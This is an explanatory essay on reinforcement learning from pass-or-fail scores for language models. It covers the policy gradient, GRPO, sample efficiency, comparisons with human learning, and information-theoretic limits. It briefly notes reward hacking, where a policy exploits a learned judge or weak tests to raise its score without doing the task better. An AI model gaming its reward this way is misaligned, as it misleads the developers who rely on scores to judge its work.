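# Sample efficiency and robust self-verification as limits on reinforcement learning from sparse feedback

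## Learning from a score at the end of an attempt

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score for the result, and changes so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. Researchers first applied the method to games, robots and other control problems. AI companies now also use it to make language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, better at mathematics, programming and long tasks that involve tools. These models usually receive one score per attempt, after writing thousands of words, and the score often records only success or failure.

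A model might have to write a program that returns the median of a list of numbers. It writes the program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A script then runs the program on ten test lists. The model receives a 1 if all ten outputs are right and a 0 otherwise. A program that fails because of one faulty line gets the same 0 as a page of gibberish, and the score doesn't identify the faulty line.

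In an overview, Wolfe maps the standard terms of reinforcement learning onto language models. The model being trained is the policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next token given the text so far. Each token it picks is an action. An attempt is one complete try at the task, from the prompt to the final result (papers also use "rollout", "episode" and "trajectory"). The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. Feedback is sparse when it arrives rarely, typically as one score at the end of a long attempt.

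A score that gives partial credit can still arrive only at the end of an attempt. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that writes and runs code over dozens of turns before a hidden set of tests grades the outcome. They define two rewards, both given only at the end: the fraction of tests passed, or 1 for passing all of them and 0 otherwise. They chose the all-or-nothing version because a fraction can reward a program whose whole approach is wrong. For example, a program that is supposed to compute a median but never sorts its input still passes any test whose list is already in order.

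A model can learn a great deal from sparse feedback, but it may have to generate a large volume of text to do so. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic problems, with one reward for a correct result and another for a correctly formatted response. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and an attempt could run to 32,768 tokens, or 65,536 late in training. Even at the lower limit, the model could write almost 17 million tokens in a single step and receive only 512 judgments of correctness.

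### Checkers and judges

Those verdicts came from a checker, an external test of correctness. DeepSeek-AI checked code by compiling it and running it on test cases, and checked mathematics with a rule that compared the final answer with the known one. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, add a third kind of checker, a parser that accepts or rejects structured output.

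Many tasks have no such test. For example, no script can establish whether a condolence letter is tactful. For these tasks, trainers use a judge, a model that scores attempts. DeepSeek-AI built a judge for helpfulness by collecting 66,000 pairs of responses, marking the preferred one in each, and training a model to give it the higher score. They did not use judges of this sort for reasoning tasks because they had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better. They did use judges in the final stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, but included preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps to limit reward hacking.

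Checkers make mistakes too. *EvalPlus*, a 2023 paper that *CodeMidas* (2026) cites in its review of coding rewards, enlarged existing test suites and exposed wrong programs that the original suites had passed. Other work in the same review describes tests that are stricter than the task specification. A checker is therefore only as reliable as its tests, but it still has an advantage over a judge because it runs a fixed procedure on the result. A judge applies a learned estimate of good work, and a policy under training can find where that estimate is wrong.

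### What a worked answer supplies

The usual alternative to learning from scores is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers token by token. A person or a stronger model writes a correct program for computing a median, and training raises the probability of each token in it, given the tokens before it. A 200-token program therefore supplies 200 targets. The correction is strongest at the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, such as those that begin the sorting step if the model tends to leave it out. Pretraining, in which a model first learns language from a huge body of text, uses the same next-token prediction.

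Such training is also comparatively stable. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports a run in which the share of tokens the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3% in 313 steps.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers to two ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning resembles playing games without a coach. The result reflects the learner's own moves, but it comes only once per game and does not identify the move that lost it. Fine-tuning resembles watching a grandmaster, where every move is instructive but a beginner will seldom reach the same positions. Dense targets are therefore not enough on their own. A model that has only studied good programs has had little practice at recovering from its own bad first line, and in a long task an early mistake can lead it further and further from its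 training data. Fine-tuning also needs someone to write the answers first, which is unnecessary in reinforcement learning when a test script can grade the model's own solutions.

### The policy gradient

A score has no built-in direction. The test script returns 0 or 1, and no amount of calculus on the script will show how to adjust billions of parameters inside the model. The policy gradient gets round this by changing the probabilities of what the model did. For an attempt with a single final reward R, the formula is

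∇J = E[ R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

J is the average reward the policy receives, which for 0-or-1 rewards is its pass rate, the probability p that an attempt succeeds. ∇J is the gradient of J, the direction to move the parameters so that J rises fastest. On the right, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to token aₜ after the preceding text sₜ. The gradient of the logarithm of that probability is the direction that makes the same token more likely after the same text. The sum runs over every token the model wrote. R multiplies the whole sum, and E is the average over many attempts by the current policy.

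Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the full derivation. The average reward J is a sum over all possible attempts of each attempt's probability times its reward. Changing the parameters changes the probabilities but not the reward of any given attempt. By the chain rule, the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of J is also an average over attempts, and a trainer can estimate it by sampling some. The gradient contains a sum over tokens because an attempt's probability is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The probabilities of anything the outside world contributes, such as the output of a command the agent ran, drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the model's parameters.

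*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) called this method REINFORCE and showed that its average update points in a direction that increases expected reward. The paper also covers episodes with a single reward at the end, which multiplies a sum over all the time steps. Its simplest unit makes a yes-or-no choice. For a given reward, the change in the unit's weights is proportional to y − p, where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and p is the probability of yes. This factor is 0.1 for a yes that had probability 0.9 and 0.9 for a yes that had probability 0.1, so a rewarded choice changes the policy more when it was less likely.

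The formula is correct only on average, and any one attempt gives a very noisy estimate. If a program passes its tests but contains a pointless comment, the formula raises the probability of the comment along with everything else in the program. This effect averages out only over further attempts, some with the comment and some without.

### Baselines and the advantage

With the plain formula and rewards of 0 and 1, failures contribute nothing because R is zero, and every success gets the same weight however hard the task is. Trainers correct this by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward. The result is the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than expected. If the model passes a task 90% of the time, a success has a weight of 0.1 and a failure −0.9. If it passes 10% of the time, a success has a weight of 0.9 and a failure −0.1.

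Subtracting a baseline does not change the average gradient, provided the baseline does not depend on the action. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together, and a constant push applied to every choice in proportion to its probability cancels out exactly. Subtracting the baseline does reduce the noise. The mean square of the weight falls from 0.9 to 0.09 on the 90% task but only from 0.1 to 0.09 on the 10% task, so a baseline helps much less on hard tasks, where successes are rare.

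In PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the method behind much early training on human preferences, a second network called a value model or critic predicts the expected reward separately at each token. A good critic can therefore detect that an attempt went wrong halfway through. But the critic is typically about as large as the policy, and Verma points out that it needs its own training and passes its errors on to the policy when its predictions drift.

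### One GRPO update, worked through

Shao and colleagues removed the critic in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, has the policy attempt the same task several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. Every attempt in the group faced the same prompt, so the comparison allows for the task's difficulty without anyone having to estimate it. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their average:

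advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes four median programs and one passes.

| Attempt | What the program does | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sorts the list, averages the middle two if the length is even | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| B | Sorts the list, ignores the even case | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
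| C | Does not sort | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| D | Does not sort | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from it are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. Dividing 0.75 and −0.25 by 0.433 gives the advantages in the last column. (Some software divides by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation, which gives 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.) Pu and colleagues give the general rule that when only one of n attempts succeeds, its advantage is √(n − 1) and each failure's is −1/√(n − 1).

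GRPO now attaches each attempt's advantage to every token in that attempt. All of A's tokens receive 1.73, including any clumsy ones, and all of B's receive −0.58, including the correct line that sorts the list. Comparing the attempts partly corrects this. Suppose the four programs are equally long and share an opening line. That line receives 1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which cancel, so it becomes neither more nor less likely. At the next line, A and B sort and C and D do not. Sorting receives 1.73 − 0.58, about 1.15, and not sorting receives about −1.15. The policy shifts towards sorting even though it received no feedback on that step specifically. However, the cancellation depends on the attempts passing through identical text, and attempts of ten thousand tokens diverge early. After that, only averaging over many attempts separates the good steps from the bad.

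Bay and Yearick show that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update equals the standard deviation of the rewards times the difference between the average gradient of the correct attempts and that of the incorrect ones. In this example the standard deviation is 0.433. It would be 0.5, its highest possible value, with two successes in four, and zero if all four attempts had the same result.

GRPO limits the size of each update with a method from PPO. For each token, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the one the token had when the model wrote it. Once a token in A has become, say, 20% more likely, or a token in B 20% less likely, it contributes no further gradient from this batch. A limit of 20% is typical, but DeepSeek-AI set a far wider one in the first stage of training DeepSeek-R1, after finding that a narrow limit cut off the gradient for many tokens. A further penalty usually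 discourages the policy from straying far from a reference model, often the one it started as. The model then writes a new set of attempts and the cycle repeats.

Researchers disagree about parts of this calculation. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each attempt, so if one failed attempt is ten times as long as another, each of its tokens is penalized a tenth as much. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu and colleagues argue that this may partly explain why responses grew longer as DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained. They also object to dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always passes or almost always fails. Without that division, the advantages in the table would be 0.75 and −0.25. Lambert sees a drawback in dropping it, since a hard task with a single success in the group may be the most useful one to learn from.

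In both versions, the model learned only by comparing the four scores from four runs of a test script. How far such training can go depends partly on how much a learner gets from each piece of outside feedback, and partly on whether it can reliably judge if a program works when there is no test script to run. Some people who follow the field think these are the abilities in which AI systems most trail humans.

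## What sample efficiency measures

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per unit of experience, so its value depends on the unit chosen. One step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, for example, includes 32 problems, 512 attempts and millions of tokens. A method that halves one of these counts may leave the others unchanged or raise them.

| Unit | What it counts | When it is the limit |
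|---|---|---|
| Distinct task | Different problems, each with a way to score it | Good problems are hard to find or write |
| Attempt | Complete tries, including repeats of the same task | Each try costs something, such as wear on a robot |
| Outside score | Verdicts from people or checkers | Experts or laboratory tests supply the verdicts |
| Token | Text the model generates | Attempts are long |
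| Compute | Arithmetic, both for attempts and for updates | Hardware is scarce |
| Real-world time | Hours or months until the result is known | The outcome is slow, as with a new business |

A trainer can often save on one unit by spending more of another. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured this exchange on simulated control tasks. They used methods that learn to predict future reward and can train repeatedly on stored experience. If σ is the number of updates per new piece of data, the data needed to reach a given performance was roughly

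D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^α

where D_min, α and β are constants fitted to the results. More updates extract more from each piece of data, but in this formula no number of updates brings the requirement below D_min. Meanwhile the compute bill goes up. Rybkin and colleagues combine the two in a single budget, compute + δ × data, where δ is the price of one piece of data. In a fast simulator δ is close to zero and it makes sense to be wasteful with data. On a physical robot δ is high, and the same method could be a poor choice.

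Human labels are another expensive kind of data. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on human choices between two responses to the same prompt. The model wrote sixteen responses to each prompt, and a hundred small networks predicted which of any two the rater would prefer. The rater then saw the pair on which those predictions varied most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a remark, a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" is more informative than one between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which would teach the model almost nothing.

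With this selection and updates after every batch of labels, training on fewer than 20,000 labels matched the results of a conventional method using 200,000. The number of generated responses fell much less, from 400,000 (two per label) to about 320,000 (sixteen per label). The rater was a larger model imitating human preferences, so the tenfold reduction in labels may not carry over to human raters. The paper forecasts a thousandfold reduction at a million labels by extending a fitted curve far beyond the range of the experiment.

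### Three hard cases

AlphaZero's sample efficiency looks very good or very poor depending on what is counted. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules and by playing itself, without any human games. It played 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go in training. A person playing one game an hour without stopping would need about 5,000 years to play 44 million. AlphaZero also ran 800 simulations of possible continuations before each move in training. Yet the chess training took only nine hours, because 5,000 specialised chips generated games in parallel. The method needed no human examples and little real-world time, but a huge number of attempts and a great deal of compute. So many attempts were practical because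 a computer can use the rules of chess to determine who won with very little compute.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small mathematics model on a single problem, which asked for the wind speed that would put a certain pressure on a sail. Each batch held 128 copies of the problem, and the model answered each copy eight times, making 1,024 attempts per step. Its accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0% to 74.0% in 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts. Training on a set of 1,209 problems, with the same number of attempts per step, reached 75.2% after 1,160 steps. Training on one problem therefore produced nearly the same accuracy as training on 1,209, but took more attempts. To choose the problem, the team first trained on the full set for 500 steps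 and ranked its problems, although most of the others they tried alone also produced large gains.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the scores. Before training, the model already answered 12.7 to the sail problem in 57.8% of samples. That is more accurate than the 12.8 in the answer key, so the problem can hardly have taught it much new mathematics. Part of the gain came from learning to present answers in the expected format. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward and kept only a term that encourages varied output, accuracy still rose to 63.4%. Dividing the whole gain by the number of scores would therefore overstate how much each score contributed.

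*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single mathematics problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that training on a synthetic problem that combines several subjects improved it more. The "one sample" in the title is again a single task, which the model attempts more than once.

In in-context learning, a model learns something from its prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Samuel Knoche writes in the essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) that a leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once. This is very efficient if we count only the examples in the prompt, but the model needed trillions of tokens of pretraining before it could do it.

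### Patel's comparison with people

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that models learn far less efficiently than people. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which he says comes to about 200 million tokens by adulthood. That is about right if he means waking hours, since eighteen years at sixteen hours a day is about 105,000 hours, or 210 million words. The token count would be somewhat higher because tokens are a little shorter than words on average. Knoche gives a broadly similar estimate of about 100 million words for a 12-year-old.

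Patel's other premise is that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He concludes that the difference is close to a million-fold, but that figure fits only the upper part of his range:

| Training tokens | Multiple of 200 million |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| 15 trillion (Llama 3.1) | 75,000 |
| 40 trillion (Llama 4 Scout) | 200,000 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 |
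| 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

The two named models are open, and Knoche lists their token counts. Those counts make "about a hundred thousand" easier to defend than "a million", though the gap is still enormous.

A more serious problem is that the ratio compares amounts of data without holding performance equal. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens has learned far more law, medicine and programming than any 18-year-old, and Knoche notes that even language models from 2022 predicted the next word better than people do. But an 18-year-old can learn many jobs that models still struggle with. Nobody knows how many tokens a model would need to only match an ordinary adult.

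The token comparison also measures only pretraining, not learning from rewards or learning within a session. Patel's evidence on reinforcement learning is rougher. He points out that a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while GRPO has a model make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. He adds that AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and grading criteria for each skill.

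Patel tries to make a fairer comparison with driving. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and Patel says that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even when the teenager's 16 years of earlier life are included. Those years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Knoche reports that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is 330 million hours, or about 3,600 times the teenager's total, which supports Patel's estimate. Waymo's 200 million autonomous miles come to only about 70 times the teenager's total, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

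### Evolution and the senses

One objection is that people start with the results of billions of years of evolution, so evolution should count as part of their data. Patel replies that the human genome, which he puts at 3 gigabytes, is too small to hold anything like the weights of a frontier model, which take up terabytes. The genome is actually smaller than he says, since its roughly 3 billion base pairs would fit in 750 megabytes at two bits each. But a small genome can specify a good learning method, and Patel accepts that evolution probably supplied something like this.

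Knoche gives more importance to what people already know when they start a new task. He cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and enemies. Completion time rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. People evidently learn games quickly in part because they start with useful assumptions, though the experiment doesn't show which of these are inherited and which are learned in childhood.

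Patel's better reply is to compare a person and a model that have both had a general education. He argues that a person who can program does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while even a pretrained model needs large amounts of expert data for each new skill. This comparison avoids the question of how to count evolution. In-context learning weakens the argument, because a model can sometimes use a new language after reading its manual.

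Counting sensory input reverses the original comparison. Knoche estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, after allowing for the overlap between them. Over 200 million waking seconds, roughly the first 12 years of life, that is 300 terabytes. Forty trillion tokens of text take up about 80 terabytes. The child has therefore received about four times as much data as the model, or about fifteen times as much if the text is compressed.

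However, much visual input is repetitive, and bits are a poor measure of useful experience. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on Knoche's essay, estimates that more than 99% of sensory data is visual. Yet people born blind are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that directly require sight. Since people can lack most of the extra data with so little effect on general ability, it probably does not explain much of the gap. Byrnes adds that a fair count should also include the images used to train models.

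### Replay and model size

People also go over past events and imagine future ones, so they may learn from each experience many times. Some programs do this explicitly, including EfficientZero, which learns a model of a game and practises inside it. Patel discusses it in a follow-up essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a person who had played for the same time, but it plays dozens of simulated games for every step in the real one. In the results Knoche cites, its successor beat the human score on 15 of 26 games, but scored 100 on one game where the human score was about 70,000.

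Whether such a program is more efficient than a person depends on whether simulated play counts. It should not count if the aim is to save real-world interaction, but Byrnes argues that it should if the aim is to understand how people and machines differ. He would consider AlphaZero's 40 million games important even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and played the rest "in its head". He also argues that replaying memories cannot greatly increase a person's total experience, because someone absorbed in a memory pays little attention to anything new. This argument would fail if the brain replayed events unconsciously and much faster than real time, which Byrnes finds implausible, though he did not explain why in the discussion.

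Another possible explanation is size. Larger models generally need less data, and the brain has some 150 trillion synapses, many more than the estimated number of parameters in the largest models. Patel replies with the scaling law from the 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, which predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

If a developer has divided compute well between model size and data, the A and B terms are similar. An infinitely large model would remove the A term, so the B term could roughly double without increasing the error. With b at about 0.3, doubling B/D^b means dividing D by 2^(1/0.3), or about 10. Increasing model size alone therefore cannot close a 100,000-fold gap in data, if the law holds that far outside the range in which researchers measured it. The law describes one family of models and does not cover a brain that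 learns by different rules.

### Learning within a session and spreading the cost

Some optimists think the data used in training matters little. As Patel describes their view in the follow-up, a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so the important measure is how quickly the model learns within each session. Models have been improving by that measure.

The difficulty is keeping what the model learns. Patel calculates that one version of Llama 3 stores 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, the text it can currently take into account. Its 70 billion weights, spread over 15 trillion training tokens, amount to only 0.075 bits per token, about 35 million times less. These figures measure storage, not understanding, but they show why keeping every past session in context would take a lot of memory. Moving the lessons into the weights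 instead requires large amounts of data again. The coding tool Cursor does update a model from use, but it trains on more than 400 million requests a day, all for the same objective.

Spreading the cost of training over many users works well for common tasks. Patel says that a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer would not be worth training, but a model that did so could serve everyone. Knoche argues that models could automate many jobs even if they always needed 100 times as much data as people.

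Running many attempts in parallel works less well when a task cannot be repeated easily. A thousand agents can each try to add the same feature to an identical copy of a program. If they all practised on Amazon's real checkout page, they would be blocked, so developers have to build copies of such sites. No one can build a faithful copy of an election or a new company, where one attempt may take years and the conditions never recur. More computers will not produce more real results in these cases, so progress depends on how much a model can learn from each result.

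## How much a pass-or-fail score can teach

Information theory sets a ceiling on how much a learner can get from one result. It measures information in bits, according to how surprising an event is. An event with probability q carries −log₂ q bits when it happens, so heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit and a one-in-a-hundred event carries 6.6. If an attempt passes with probability p, a success carries −log₂ p bits and a failure carries −log₂(1 − p). Weighting these by how often they happen gives the average for one score, known as its entropy:

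H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate p | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per score, H(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

Suppose a model gets a mathematics problem right in 1% of its attempts. Showing it the right answer would give it 6.6 bits of information, the same as a passing score. But 99% of attempts fail, and a failure gives almost no information because it is so predictable. The average score therefore carries only 0.08 bits. The model needs 100 attempts on average to find the answer by itself, and those 100 scores carry about 8 bits in total, slightly more than it would get from being shown the answer.

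H(p) is a ceiling because the model wrote the attempt itself and only the score came from outside. No later calculation on the score can add information about the task that the score did not contain. (An agent that also reads error messages as it works receives more.)

GRPO scores attempts in groups. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) puts the limit for a group of K attempts at log₂(K + 1) bits, which is enough to record how many passed. That seems too low, because GRPO also uses which ones passed. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives K × H(p) instead. For four median programs with a pass rate of 25%, the two formulas give 2.3 and 3.2 bits.

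A score can teach much less than the ceiling allows. Anyone who knows the right answer can grade every attempt, so a score can't give more information about the problem than the answer does. Yet at a pass rate of 90%, the table lists 0.47 bits for a score and only 0.15 bits for the right answer. The extra bits only reflect whether the model happened to pick one of its wrong answers on that attempt.

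A score can also be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes this point about raters who compare two responses. If the raters split evenly, the responses may be equally good, or the raters may not be paying attention. An inattentive rater's labels can be as random as a coin toss and reveal almost nothing about which response is better.

A checker's mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose the pass rate is 1% and the checker also accepts 1% of wrong attempts. The entropy of its verdicts rises from 0.08 to 0.14 bits, but the information they carry about correctness falls to 0.06 bits, because half of the attempts it accepts are now wrong.

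### The comparison with pretraining

The philosopher Toby Ord used this ceiling to compare reinforcement learning with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11. Ord estimates that late in pretraining, the model can predict the next token from the preceding text so well that it has only about 3 bits left to learn from each one.

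In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail score gives at most 1 bit per attempt, which Ord divides by the number of tokens in the attempt. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem and the May 2025 version used about 23,000, so Ord treats less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens as typical. Agents that work on longer tasks get even less. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, let OpenAI's o3 model use about 16 million tokens per task, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half. Ord guesses that about a million of those tokens were output, which gives less than 1 bit per million output tokens.

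Taken at face value, these figures mean that pretraining provides between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning. Ord summarizes the difference as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, and the number depends heavily on how long the attempts are.

The information a model gets per unit of compute is the number of samples that compute can produce times the bits in each sample. Long attempts reduce the number of samples, and a low pass rate also makes the bits per sample very small. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 has a 1-in-100,000 chance of guessing the next token. Showing it the correct token provides 16.6 bits. Telling it only whether its guess was right provides 0.00018 bits on average, about 90,000 times less, even though the attempt is just one token long.

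Scaling laws suggest that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes roughly the same amount of compute. If so, a model that learned only from scores would spend most of its training at pass rates so low that each score carries almost no information. Pretraining lets a language model skip that stage. In games, self-play avoids it because an opponent of equal strength keeps the chance of winning near 50%, where a win-or-lose result carries the most information.

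Ord cautions that the ceiling is an upper limit, and a model may learn less. He also notes that a graded reward can carry more than 1 bit. A 32-bit number could in principle carry 32, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is always relevant to the task, but text used for training also includes details that hardly matter for anything, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

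Ord still thinks the gap is large enough to have practical effects, and suggests that it shows up as a lack of breadth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at particular Atari games, but training on one game usually made the system worse at learning another. Similarly, as companies rely more on reinforcement learning, he expects models to do well on the skills they are trained on, with fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. This is still a hypothesis, and the report that training on a single mathematics problem improved answers in physics and biology counts somewhat against it. But that improvement could have come from the model learning to work more carefully or format its answers better, which would help in every subject.

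### What the bits are about

Language models can improve a lot from few scores, even though each score carries little information. One possible explanation is that most of the bits in pretraining are about something other than success at the task, while every bit in a correct score is about that success.

A worked answer shows the difference. Suppose a model writes a correct median program with probability p, and we show it one of the correct programs it might have written. The surprise splits into two parts:

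−log₂ P(program) = −log₂ p − log₂ P(program, given that it is correct)

If p is 1%, the first part is 6.6 bits. A 200-token program with one bit of surprise per token carries 200 bits. The other 193 specify which of the many correct programs this is, such as its variable names or whether it has comments. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce all 200 bits. Morris and colleagues argue that it has to, because a single example doesn't show which of its features made it correct. When the model learns from scores instead, the irrelevant features average out over many attempts. The other 193 bits can still be useful, though, since a program by a better programmer may contain a better method.

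In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on solutions it had written itself. Training on only the correct solutions raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 29.8% to 39.8%. Using the incorrect ones as well, with negative weight, raised it to 50.2%, about the same as a conventional reinforcement learning run. This fits the idea that contrast helps to isolate what matters. A simpler explanation is that training on successes alone throws away the information in the failures.

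Other parts of the reply are conjecture. In a stronger version, the irrelevant bits act as noise that stops pretraining from refining any one skill, and a reward focused on one task lets the model make finer adjustments that it had missed. This would explain why performance can rise so quickly, but it is not a measured result. The claim that a score is "all signal" also needs qualifying, because GRPO applies the score to every token and any single update is still very noisy. The reply also includes an important concession to Ord, that although a few well-aimed bits can adjust a model already close to the goal, they could not teach it a language from scratch.

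Counting bits also leaves out computation. A mathematics problem with one answer already determines that answer, so strictly speaking the answer adds no information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) writes this as H(Y | X) = 0, where X is the problem and Y the answer. The 6.6 bits in the earlier example measure what one model cannot yet work out. A model can therefore improve by making better use of the information it already has.

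AlphaZero became strong at chess with little information from game results. It trained on 44 million games, each ending in a win, a loss or a draw. One such result carries at most 1.6 bits, so together they supplied at most 70 million bits, or about 9 megabytes. But AlphaZero also trained on what its searches found before each move, so much of its skill came from computation using the rules of chess.

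### Learning with 13 parameters

If reinforcement learning supplies few bits, a very small change to the model should be able to hold them. Researchers can test this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Much of a model consists of large grids of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. The width of B, called the rank, determines how many numbers LoRA trains. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has almost 17 million entries, but at rank 1, B and A together have only 8,192.

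*LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines Lab, reports training Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. The 320,000 scores could carry at most one bit each. A rank-1 adapter for the whole model, with about 3 million parameters, reached the same accuracy as training every weight. But in supervised fine-tuning on large datasets, low-rank adapters fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity.

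Morris and colleagues went much further. They fixed a set of random changes to the model in advance and trained only the few numbers that set how much of each change to apply, using the same numbers in every layer. Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, which has 7,500 school-level word problems for training and a separate test set. They ran GRPO for three passes through the training problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, or about 90,000 attempts in total.

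| Trained parameters | Accuracy after GRPO | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same accuracy as reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning fills the limited space with details of the examples, while reinforcement learning uses it for what raises the reward.

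The jump from 76% to 91% probably overstates how much the model learned about arithmetic. In a second set of experiments in the same paper, with a different prompt and training set, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from learning to follow the expected format. The harder tests in the second set are more convincing evidence of learning. Training 13 parameters raised the average over six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight, which raised it to 55.2%.

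The result also depends on the model. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five parameters, and Qwen generally needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama for the same performance. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. All of their tests are in mathematics.

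The 208 bits select one of 2²⁰⁸ possible adjustments to a model with 7.6 billion parameters. They are not a complete description of how to solve word problems, because they are meaningless without that model. The experiment shows that 208 bits were enough to specify a good adjustment, at least for this model and these tasks.

### What the adapters store

A small adapter can be enough for a task, but that doesn't show what a larger one would store. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured this directly in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* They trained a small Qwen model separately with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, using the same 2.2-million-parameter adapter for each. Both methods made three passes over 2,000 three-digit addition problems, with GRPO sampling eight answers per problem. Accuracy rose from 77% to about 94% with either method.

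They then calculated how many bits it would take to encode the correct answers using the trained model's predictions. If the answers to training examples take fewer bits than the answers to similar unseen ones, the adapter has stored something about those particular examples. They subtracted the same difference measured in adapters trained on other additions, which left about 193 bits specific to the training examples for supervised fine-tuning and about 57 for GRPO. Both amounts are tiny when spread over 2,000 examples, and the measurements vary by tens of bits between runs, but supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much as GRPO at equal accuracy.

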